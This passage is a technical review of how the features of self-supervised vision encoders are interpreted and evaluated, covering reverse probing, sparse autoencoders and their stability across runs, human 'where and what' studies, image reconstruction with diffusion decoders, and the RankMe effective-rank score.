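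The two scores can also move in opposite directions when a method trains for longer. Training SwAV for 800 epochs instead of 200 raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 75.3% but lowered its reverse-probing score from 69.18 to 68.79. For MoCo v2, longer training raised both scores.

Laina and colleagues found that methods that cluster images during training tend to score higher than others of similar accuracy. Their groups may make more sense to people. K-means may also suit features that already lie in compact groups, although SwAV trains with clusters and did not benefit.

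The score also depends on which attributes are used. For MoCo v3, ImageNet's categories alone gave a score of 67.7, and adding scene attributes raised it by only 0.3. For MoCo v1, the categories gave 47.7 and scenes added 2.9. The highest scores therefore came largely from clusters that resemble ImageNet's categories, and an encoder that grouped images by a property nobody had labelled would score poorly. But the extra attributes explained some groupings that ImageNet's labels cannot. For example, two of MoCo v2's clusters contained French horns, and the attribute "person" helped to distinguish them.

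### Sparse autoencoders

Reverse probing gives one number for a whole encoder and needs a list of attributes in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, and it looks for the individual directions that make up the features. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the outputs of a frozen encoder. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write it as

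$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

where *x* is the feature vector, *b* is a learned offset and *z* is the code. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent and has its own direction, a row of *W*<sub>dec</sub>. The decoder rebuilds *x* by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The set of directions is the dictionary, and it is usually several times larger than the number of coordinates in *x*.

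The function σ makes most latents zero. In a TopK autoencoder, it keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Older versions apply ReLU and add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. TopK autoencoders can drop the penalty, since *K* already fixes the number of active latents.

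Suppose the dog, car and tree directions from the earlier example serve as both encoder and decoder weights, with no offset, and σ sets negative values to zero and keeps at most two latents. A picture with a car of strength 2 has the features (−1, 1.73). Multiplying these by the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the features exactly. Each of the three latents has a clear meaning, although both of the original units were ambiguous.

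Now suppose the picture shows a dog of strength 2 and a car of strength 1. The features are (1.5, 0.87), the products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The car is missing from the code, and the squared error is 0.75. The features still contain the car, because they equal twice the dog direction plus the car direction, but this encoder cannot recover those strengths. Training would adjust the weights, and directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions can interfere much less, but a concept missing from the code may still be present in the features.

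Rotating the features leaves the autoencoder's codes and error unchanged if its weights and offset are rotated with them. An autoencoder therefore cannot be used to distinguish encoder A from its rotated copy C. This insensitivity to rotation is an advantage for Vision Transformers, where there is no obvious reason to treat individual axes as special.

Nothing in the loss refers to human concepts. The usual argument that latents will be meaningful relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store human concepts along nearly perpendicular directions and use few of them at once. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, treating latents as candidate features, some of which may be useful only to the network.

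### Tests against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues checked latents against concepts that people had marked in images. They used a bird dataset with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with object labels. They trained autoencoders on features from DINOv2 and from CLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with captions. For each concept, they looked for the latent whose active images best matched the labelled ones, using

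$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

They also tried groups of up to three latents. A greedy search picked the best latent, set aside the images it covered, then picked another for the rest. An image counted as a match if any latent in the group was active. This rule suits a concept split into subtypes, with, for example, one latent for spotted sparrows and another for spotted woodpeckers, but not a concept indicated only when two latents are active together.

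Groups of latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did. For CLIP, though, every kind of autoencoder scored well below a linear probe trained on the same features. The probe could read the attributes from those features, so they contained the information, but much of it had no dedicated latents in the dictionary.

A latent can match a concept by correlation alone, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For example, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, or an umbrella disappears from a street. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of the plain-to-spotted edits, the latents for "plain" switch off in 50%, and neither group ever changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

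For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to 2,048 latents, but their scores on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that merely co-occurs with an attribute. On everyday scenes, however, one design's scores on edited pairs kept improving up to 2,048 latents. An untrained autoencoder scored near zero on edited pairs, as it should. A popular alternative, which measures how closely the images that activate a latent resemble one another, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

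Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a latent can be summed up in words. Their software captions each part of an image. A language model infers a latent's concept from the captions and the latent's activations, then uses that concept to predict the activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. They trained 27 autoencoders on features from DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained on captions) and a supervised Vision Transformer. All 27 explained at least 89% of the variance in the features, but the average score for each autoencoder ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43.

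Low scores are hard to interpret here. Captions discard visual detail, so a perfectly consistent latent might score badly because the captions omit what it responds to. Many of the autoencoders were also not very sparse, with nine using about half of their latents on each patch and another nine using about a fifth. The nine that used under 1% scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the method's scores with those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62, but the comparison covered only two latents and 14 images, and the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

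Their firmer result is that the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality mostly do not agree. Good reconstruction, a tidy dictionary and latents that a language model can explain did not reliably occur together, so showing one does not establish the others.

### Whether a second run finds the same latents

If latents are the real components of a network's features, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should find the same ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this on several vision encoders. They paired the directions of two dictionaries one to one in the best possible way and averaged the cosine similarity:

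$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

where π is a pairing and every direction has length 1. A repeated run should score 1. TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 scored about 0.5 across four runs that differed only in their random seed. Fel and colleagues read this, as a first approximation, as half the concepts surviving and half being new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction had moved by about 60 degrees.

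In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) counted latents individually and accepted a match if any direction in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the latent. By this more lenient test, 84% of DINOv2's latents had a match, compared with only 51% of DINOv3's.

Work on language models suggests why runs differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none, but the unstable latents from different runs spanned much the same region of the feature space. Any two perpendicular lines in a plane can serve as its axes, and the autoencoders seem to have learned different axes for the same planes. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction,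 much less than removing a far smaller number of stable ones.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8%, and allowing more latents to be active at once increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper increase in instability, also for text, with about 64% of latents stable at *K* = 64, 56% at *K* = 128 and almost none at *K* = 256.

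Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting latents recurred across runs, yet automatic methods still produced convincing explanations for them. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network learned. The evidence is much stronger when the latent is also compared with those from a second run and from an untrained network.

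Fel and colleagues propose fixing this by requiring every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real feature vectors. The constraint made repeated runs agree much more closely, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed the features as well as standard autoencoders do. But the constraint also limits where any run can place the directions, so agreement alone does not show that they are the right ones.

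### Present, separable and understandable

These experiments test three properties that are easy to confuse.

| Property of a concept | Meaning | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Some probe can recover it from the features | A flexible probe, with controls |
| Separable | A simple readout isolates it from other content | A linear probe, or one latent |
| Understandable | People can tell what the readout responds to | Asking people to predict or describe it |

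The encoder that arranged its pictures along a line represented texture, but no linear probe could separate the pictures by texture. Whether an attribute can be separated also depends on the readout. In the bird images, a linear probe separated attributes that no small group of latents did.

A direction can be separable without being understandable. For example, a latent could respond reliably to a mixture of curvature, lighting and background that helps the network but has no name. People may also wrongly believe they understand a latent, so a test must require them to give answers that can be shown to be wrong.

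### Asking people where and what

Earlier studies showed people images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two new images would also activate it. Colin and colleagues found that this design is flawed because different networks have different baseline scores. When they replaced the helpful examples with images that gave almost no information about the unit, people should have been right half the time. Instead, they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a Vision Transformer, probably by ruling out the wrong answer.

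Colin and colleagues compared six Vision Transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained with labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 with self-supervision, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the patch features of each network, with *K* = 38. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three latents from each network that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. Participants saw nine real images that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image designed to activate it.

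In the "where" test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to respond. Let *p* be the share of the photograph's pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let *p*<sub>μ</sub> be the same share for the average heatmap value. The score, called localizability, is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

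If a heatmap's average value is higher than the values of 70% of its pixels, and a click lands on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of them, the score is 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.4 in this example and less on more concentrated heatmaps.

In the "what" test, participants described the latent in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model scored plausibility by comparing the description with the image regions that most activated the latent. A language model scored agreement by comparing different people's descriptions. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table gives localizability out of 100.

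| Encoder | Where: median localizability | What: plausibility | What: agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four newer encoders, which are about the same size, on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2 but did worst on it in two of the three tests. Unstable latents do not explain the ranking, because excluding those that did not reappear in a second run changed each network's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

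The size of the gap is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. The choice of latents may also favour the supervised networks, because all the latents used matter for ImageNet's categories, which people defined and which supervised networks are trained to predict.

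### A null result from six models

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on ImageNet classification, segmentation or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, but six models are too few to support so strong a conclusion.

The rank correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which is consistent with a severe trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. The correlation between plausibility and segmentation was stronger, at −0.77, but still not significant at the usual threshold. All six correlations between the three human measures and performance on classification and segmentation were negative. These are not six independent results, since they come from the same models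 and the human measures mostly agree, but they suggest a trade-off at least as much as they suggest no relationship. The study does show that better benchmark scores do not reliably bring more understandable features, since DINOv2 matched CLIP on ImageNet accuracy but scored almost 9 points lower on localizability.

The same caution applies to the study's positive finding. Networks whose latents respond in small, concentrated areas had higher localizability (rank correlation 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (correlation 0.99). Colin and colleagues measured concentration on the same kind of heatmap that they showed participants and used to score their clicks, so the method may account for part of the link with localizability. The link with descriptions is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from six models that differ in many ways at once.

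DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 fits this explanation, since Gram anchoring keeps patch features from blurring into the rest of the image. But the encoders also differ in training images and patch size, among other things. Training one network with and without anchoring, then repeating the human tests on both versions, would show how much of the 8.6-point difference comes from anchoring.

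## Reconstructing images from features

Someone naming a latent from the images that activate it has to guess which shared property matters. Another approach, feature inversion, turns the features back into a picture. As Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) recount in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted an image's pixels until a network's activations matched those of a target photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network, a decoder, to produce the picture in one pass.

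If a decoder turns a feature vector into a picture of a brown dog on a lawn, the vector may record the lawn or the decoder may have added it, and a single picture does not show which. To tell the difference, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, generated several pictures from each vector. Details that recur in all of them are evidence of what the vector records, while those that vary suggest what it leaves out.

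### Conditioning a diffusion model on a representation

Bordes and colleagues use a diffusion model as their generator. During training it receives photographs with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The generator also receives the photograph's representation from a frozen encoder. A linear layer reduces this representation from 2,048 numbers to 512, which then adjust the scale and offset of activations throughout the generator. Training requires no labels, but each encoder requires its own generator.

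If *f* is the encoder, a perfect generator given the vector *h* would draw pictures with probability

$$p(x \mid h) \propto p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = h]$$

The last factor is 1 for pictures that the encoder maps to *h* and 0 for all others. The factor before it measures how common a picture is among the generator's training images. The only possible pictures are therefore those that the encoder maps to *h*, and the most likely of these are the ones most common among the training images.

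In the earlier example of discs and squares, reconstructing a striped disc from its features would produce only striped discs with encoder A (shape and texture), but striped and plain discs equally often with encoder B (shape and noise). Encoder C, the rotated copy of A, would produce the same images as A, because neither rotation nor any other invertible change to the features affects which images share a vector. Reconstruction can therefore reveal differences in the content of features, but not in how that content is organised.

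Real generators are imperfect, so Bordes and colleagues encoded the generated pictures and ranked 50,000 validation photographs by their closeness to each one. For DINO and Barlow Twins, the original photograph had a mean rank of 1.00, which means it was almost always the closest. The mean rank was 1.16 for SimCLR and 5.65 for a network trained with labels.

### What survives in the representation

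Pictures generated from a self-supervised network's representation of an animal kept even its pose and size. Pictures generated from the embedding varied much more, which is consistent with the embedding's lower accuracy under a linear probe.

Bordes and colleagues then altered a photograph and checked whether the generated pictures changed too. The representations kept the object's scale, the background's colours and whether the photograph was in colour, although training had encouraged the networks to ignore such differences. The representations did not keep vertical shifts. DINO's embedding still reflected scale but had lost the background colour. Barlow Twins' embedding, which has 8,192 numbers, kept nearly as much as the representation, so a projector does not always discard this information.

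Pictures generated from the features of the network trained with labels varied more in background and style, which suggests that its representation holds less information about them. The network's mean rank of 5.65 weakens this comparison, because some of the variation could come from the generator failing to match the vector. Bordes and colleagues instead attribute the rank to training with labels, which packs images of one category so closely together that even a small error changes which photograph is nearest.

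The method can also explain a bad accuracy score. Bordes and colleagues trained a VICReg network on images altered only by cropping. A linear probe on it scored 95% on the training images but only about 20% on validation images. Pictures generated from its representation of a guitar had the right colours but not the shape, which showed, without any colour labels, that the network had learned mostly colour and texture.

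### The decoder's prior

Suppose an encoder records that a photograph shows a cow but nothing about the ground. If 95% of the cows in the decoder's training images stand on grass, 95% of the cows it generates will too. The grass comes from the decoder's prior, which is what it has learned about typical pictures. But someone who generates eight pictures will see grass in all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and may wrongly conclude that the encoder records grass.

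Encoding the pictures again would not expose this mistake, because the encoder gives a cow on grass and a cow on sand the same vector. Re-encoding gives better evidence of what the vector leaves out. If pictures with different backgrounds all produce nearly the same vector, the encoder cannot be recording much about backgrounds.

Simpler decoders also have priors. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained theirs only to minimise squared pixel error. The best output for such a decoder is the average of all the pictures that fit the vector, and the average ground under these cows is almost entirely green. Pretrained image generators have stronger priors. *FeatInv* (2025) feeds features into one, Stable Diffusion, and prompts it for "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image", which may lead it to add detail that the features lack.

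Research on brain scans shows that reconstructed images can be misleading. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested systems that use diffusion models to turn brain activity into pictures of what a person saw. They shuffled each measurement among the test images, which should remove any information about a particular image, then generated five pictures per image and kept the best. These pictures still looked convincing. When the person had seen a plain geometric shape, the systems produced realistic pictures that looked very different from it.

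### Separating the prior from the features

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, treat this as a question of likelihood ratios. Applied to the cow, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{grass in the output} \mid \text{grass in the photograph})}{P(\text{grass in the output} \mid \text{no grass in the photograph})}$$

If the encoder ignores the ground, the decoder paints grass for 95% of cows, whether they stand on grass or sand. The ratio of the two rates is then 0.95/0.95 = 1, and grass in the output is no evidence about the features. If the decoder painted grass for 98% of the cows on grass and 10% of the cows on sand, the ratio would be 9.8.

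Measuring the denominator requires photographs that break the usual pattern, such as cows on beaches. If the reconstruction shows sand, the features almost certainly carry information about the ground. If it shows grass, either the encoder lost that information or the decoder didn't use it.

Retraining the decoder while keeping the encoder fixed can help to separate the encoder's effect on a reconstruction from the decoder's. Bordes and colleagues' ImageNet generator could not reproduce segmentation masks of street scenes, which are flat maps with one colour per kind of object. When they trained a new generator on such masks with the same DINO encoder, it reproduced them almost exactly, which showed that the representation already contained the information. A researcher could similarly train a decoder on images of cows that stand equally often on grass, sand and snow, so that the training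 data would not bias it towards grass.

Another control is to generate pictures from the category alone. Details that appear just as often in these pictures as in those generated from an individual vector are not evidence of what that vector contains. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, describes how a generator with little usable input produces a typical picture of the category.

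A second encoder can also serve as a baseline. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) tests whether networks memorise their training photographs by giving them only the edge of a photograph and trying to recover the object in the middle. A reference network not trained on the photograph placed one edge showing water near photographs of sea turtles and submarines, which often appear with water. If a network trained on the photograph leads to the correct object, memorisation is a better explanation than correlation. Reconstructions can also be compared with those from an untrained encoder.

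How people judge the pictures also matters. In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, a ratio of only 1.06. If people instead have to pick the original out of 100 candidates, they might succeed 90% of the time with genuine reconstructions and 1% with spurious ones, a ratio of 90. The candidates have to be similar, so a test of whether features record the ground should use only pictures of cows.

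### Decoders for patch features

Recent decoders start from a Vision Transformer's patch vectors instead of one vector per image. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed such a decoder to improve image generation, but their results also bear on what encoders keep. They froze encoders including DINOv2 and MAE, and trained a decoder to rebuild each photograph from 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. The vectors contain 196,608 numbers in total, as many as a 256 × 256 colour image, so lack of space does not force the encoder to discard detail. The decoder's loss combines pixel error, a perceptual distance called LPIPS and a penalty for pictures that another network can distinguish from real ones.

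Zheng and colleagues' main score, rFID, compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of originals, using the mean and covariance of features from a standard network. Lower is better. Because rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, a decoder that returned an exact copy of the wrong photograph every time would still score 0, the best possible score, if it used each photograph once. LPIPS does compare each reconstruction with its original, and *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) reports it for some of the same encoders. The table combines those LPIPS figures with Zheng and colleagues' other scores. SD-VAE, the image compressor used with Stable Diffusion, was trained for reconstruction.

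| Encoder | Linear probe on ImageNet | rFID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 0.255 |
| SD-VAE | about 8% | 0.62 | 0.14 |

DINOv2 beats SD-VAE on rFID but not on LPIPS. Its reconstructions are more realistic as a set but further from their originals than SD-VAE's, as would happen if the decoder replaced lost detail with plausible detail. MAE allows the most faithful reconstructions of the three, but DINOv2 has much higher probe accuracy, so features that reconstruct images well do not necessarily suit a linear classifier.

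*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that features with nearly equal accuracy can differ in content. It compares two sets of features from one DINOv3 encoder, the output of the last layer and the sum of the outputs of the last 23 layers. Linear probes scored 85.39% on the first and 85.24% on the second. Images reconstructed from the features had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 18.93 for the last layer and 27.03 for the sum. PSNR rises by 10 when the squared pixel error falls to a tenth, so the error was about 6.5 times larger for the last layer. The decoders' prior, meaning what they learned about images in general, is an unlikely explanation for so large a gap, because both decoders were trained on ImageNet and PSNR compares each reconstruction with its own original.

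*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) treats fine detail as missing from DINOv3's features and trains another encoder to supply it. This approach is compatible with Singh and colleagues' result if earlier layers contain the detail and the last layer has lost most of it. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes the same trend in pretrained Vision Transformers, whose deeper layers keep the meaning of an image but lose appearance and spatial detail.

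A poor reconstruction can still be caused by the decoder rather than the features. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the SigLIP 2 encoder frozen and changed only the decoder's training images. On pictures of text, rFID was 2.640 with ImageNet alone, 2.406 with 64 million web and synthetic images, and 1.621 once they added images of rendered text. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports PSNRs of 14.31, 17.50 and 25.13 from one DINOv3 layer with three different decoders. The two lower scores came from decoders trained on other combinations of layers.

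Decoders can also find content in places that researchers are unlikely to probe. One version of DINOv2 has four register tokens, extra vectors that do not belong to any patch. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs images from these four vectors alone, including a heron among foliage and an obelisk against a blue sky. The decoder learned from only 100 ImageNet categories, so some of the scenery may come from its prior rather than from the tokens.

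### Editing one sparse feature at a time

Reconstruction can also help people interpret the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change one latent, decode the result and look at what changed in the picture. If the latent has value *z*<sub>k</sub> and direction *w*<sub>k</sub>, they replace a patch vector *h* with

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

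Setting γ to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, setting it to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. They edit only the patches where the latent is most active, then pass the result through the encoder's last layer and into Singh and colleagues' decoder. In one example, the images that most activated a latent suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the latent turned the tail white.

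Comparing images decoded before and after an edit to the features controls for anything the decoder adds regardless of the features, but not for correlations in its training images. If strengthening a "cow" latent makes the decoder add grass, the latent may not represent grass at all, because the decoder could have learned to add grass from training images in which cows stand on it.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the edited reconstructions improve explanations. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, evidence about a latent and had it predict which of two new images would activate the latent more. Guessing would score 50%. For DINOv3 on one bird dataset, the model scored 66.3% with strongly activating images alone, 73.0% with weakly activating images as well, and 74.8% when the edited reconstructions were also included. Adding the reconstructions raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points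 in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and dataset, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. The reconstructions therefore add information, but usually less than ordinary, weakly activating images do.

The edits were also imprecise. Patch latents moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Class token latents, which Gu and colleagues changed by editing several related patch latents together, did so 87.0% of the time.

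### Cost, natural images and the need for judgement

Garrido and colleagues prefer a simple statistic to feature inversion because the inversion method is biased, takes a lot of computation, and is designed for natural images. Diffusion models require the most computation, since comparing ten encoders means training ten generators. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a much lighter decoder, with four transformer blocks followed by upsampling layers, on 115,000 photographs.

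The generator trained on street maps shows that the method can work beyond ordinary photographs, but the method needs many images of the new kind. It also needs someone who can interpret the output, and few people could tell which details of a tissue sample had survived, though most can see when a guitar has lost its shape.

Generators trained on natural images also hide some of what an encoder ignores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes images and sounds constructed to produce the same activations as a natural example, with no requirement that they look or sound natural. Those matched at a late stage of a network were often unrecognisable to people, whether the network was supervised or unsupervised. A generator that produces only plausible photographs would never produce such images, so its samples can make an encoder's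 measure of similarity seem closer to human perception than it is.

Reconstruction therefore works best as a way to find properties worth testing. For example, someone who notices that reconstructions keep a guitar's colours but lose its shape can label a few hundred images and measure both properties with probes.

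## Effective rank: RankMe and LiDAR

A researcher can compute effective rank in minutes from only the feature vectors of a few thousand images. It does not require labels, as probes do, or a trained decoder and someone to look at the pictures, as reconstructions do. Garrido and colleagues proposed it, under the name RankMe, for tuning self-supervised networks on unlabelled data.

Effective-rank measures are motivated by dimensional collapse, in which a network's embeddings use only a few of the available directions. If a bad training run causes this collapse, counting the directions in use might show how well a run went.

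### Computing RankMe

The researcher passes *N* images through the encoder and projector and stacks the embeddings as the rows of a matrix *Z* with *K* columns. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 images. The matrix has singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

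$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Garrido and colleagues also add a small constant to each share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The formula comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli introduced it in 2007.

| Singular values | Shares | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 |
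| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | the same numbers | 1.18 |

In the second row, the entropy is 1.213, and e<sup>1.213</sup> is 3.36. Counting the nonzero singular values would give 4 in every row. Exact counts are of little use in practice, because rounding errors turn zeros into very small numbers. An alternative is to count the values above a threshold, and across Garrido and colleagues' models this count had a correlation of 0.99 with RankMe. Garrido and colleagues preferred the entropy because it needs no threshold and also reflects how evenly the embeddings spread.

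Rotating all the embeddings, multiplying them all by the same number, or shuffling them among the images leaves RankMe unchanged. Shuffling only reorders the rows of *Z*, so the singular values stay the same even though the embeddings no longer carry information about their images. RankMe depends on the shape of the cloud of points and ignores which image each point belongs to. It therefore gives the same score of 2 to all three toy encoders from earlier: A (shape and texture), B (shape and noise of equal spread) and C (A rotated).

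Shifting every point by the same amount changes the score, because RankMe does not subtract the mean. The four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have singular values of 6 and 2, which gives a RankMe of 1.75. Adding 10 to every coordinate raises the larger singular value to 28.9 and lowers RankMe to 1.27. The spread of the points is unchanged, and a linear probe could cancel the shift with its constant term. Some later work, such as *IConE* (2026), subtracts the mean before computing effective rank, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

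### Noise can raise the score

The second row of the table has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Suppose that all four directions carry useful content, and that random noise, unrelated to the images, is added along the three weaker ones. Independent noise adds to the squares of the singular values, so raising the 2 to 4 takes 12 units of noise (16 − 4), and raising each 1 to 4 takes 15 (16 − 1). All four singular values are then 4, and RankMe rises from 3.36 to its maximum of 4.

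The change adds no content and makes the existing content harder to extract. Only 4 of the 16 units of squared spread in the second direction come from the images, and only 1 of the 16 in each of the last two. The score has improved, even though a linear probe that relied on those directions would make more mistakes on new images.

Training can also inflate effective rank. Thilak and colleagues point out that VICReg's variance and covariance penalties directly reward embeddings that spread over many directions, and that random embeddings would satisfy both. Only the term that pulls together views of the same photograph penalizes random embeddings.

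### Why rank should matter for accuracy

Garrido and colleagues support RankMe with two theorems. The Eckart–Young theorem limits how well a low-rank table can approximate another table. Let *Y* hold the correct answers, with one row per image, one column per category, a 1 in the correct column and zeros elsewhere. Let *P* be a probe's attempt to fill in the same table. If *P* has rank *R*, meaning that all its rows are combinations of only *R* of them, then

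$$\lVert Y - P \rVert_F^2 \;\geq\; \sum_{r > R} \sigma_r^2(Y)$$

where the left side is the sum of squared errors. A linear probe on embeddings of rank *R* can only produce tables of rank *R* + 1 or less, with the extra 1 coming from the probe's constants. With 1,000 equally common categories, all 1,000 singular values of *Y* are equal. If the embeddings have rank 300, the squared error is then at least 699/1,000 of what a table of zeros would give, however well someone trains the probe.

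High rank is therefore necessary for a close fit in squared error, but it is not sufficient. It ensures only that enough directions exist, and those directions may hold noise or content unrelated to the task. Encoder B has two directions, as many as a texture-and-shape task needs, but one of them is useless.

For classification, high rank is not necessary either. The probe only has to give the correct category the highest score, not a score of exactly 1. Suppose an encoder spaces 1,000 categories evenly around a circle. These features have rank 2, yet a probe whose weights for each category point towards that category's place on the circle classifies every image correctly. In practice, features scatter around the centre of their category, and neighbouring categories on this circle are only 0.36 degrees apart, so a real network with this layout would have low accuracy.

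The second theorem, Cover's, is about classification, and it implies that randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable when there are fewer points or more dimensions. Encoder A's four kinds of picture sit at the corners of a square, and there are 16 ways to label them "yes" or "no". A straight line can separate the two labels in 14 of these. The other two are the exclusive-or patterns that the linear probe failed on earlier. If the points have a third coordinate and no longer lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate the labels in all 16 cases.

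Even if the third coordinate is pure noise, four training pictures, one of each kind, will almost certainly not lie in a single plane, so a probe can fit any labels. New pictures get new random values for that coordinate, so the fit will not carry over to them. Cover's theorem is about fitting the training data, which alone is weak evidence of test accuracy.

The theorems concern exact rank, whereas RankMe is a smoothed version of it. Embeddings with singular values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an exact rank of 4 but a RankMe of only 1.18. That low score would be misleading for an unrestricted linear probe, which could give the weak directions weights 97 times larger and lose nothing. Practical probes have penalties and limited training, which make weak directions harder to use, and Garrido and colleagues note that evenly spread embeddings are easier to train probes on. The theorems don't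 cover this part of the case for RankMe, which depends on how probes are trained.

### From training embeddings to test accuracy

The theory concerns a probe's training accuracy on the embeddings of the pretraining dataset. Users care about test accuracy on the encoder's representations, often with other datasets. Garrido and colleagues list three assumptions that connect the two, and checked each on their trained networks:

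- **Linear probes do not overfit much.** Networks with higher training accuracy also had higher test accuracy.
- **Better embeddings go with better representations.** Accuracy before and after the projector rose together almost without exception.
- **Rank carries over between datasets.** The rank of a network's embeddings on ImageNet predicted the rank on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99. The relationship was looser for a dataset of car models, which has little overlap with ImageNet.

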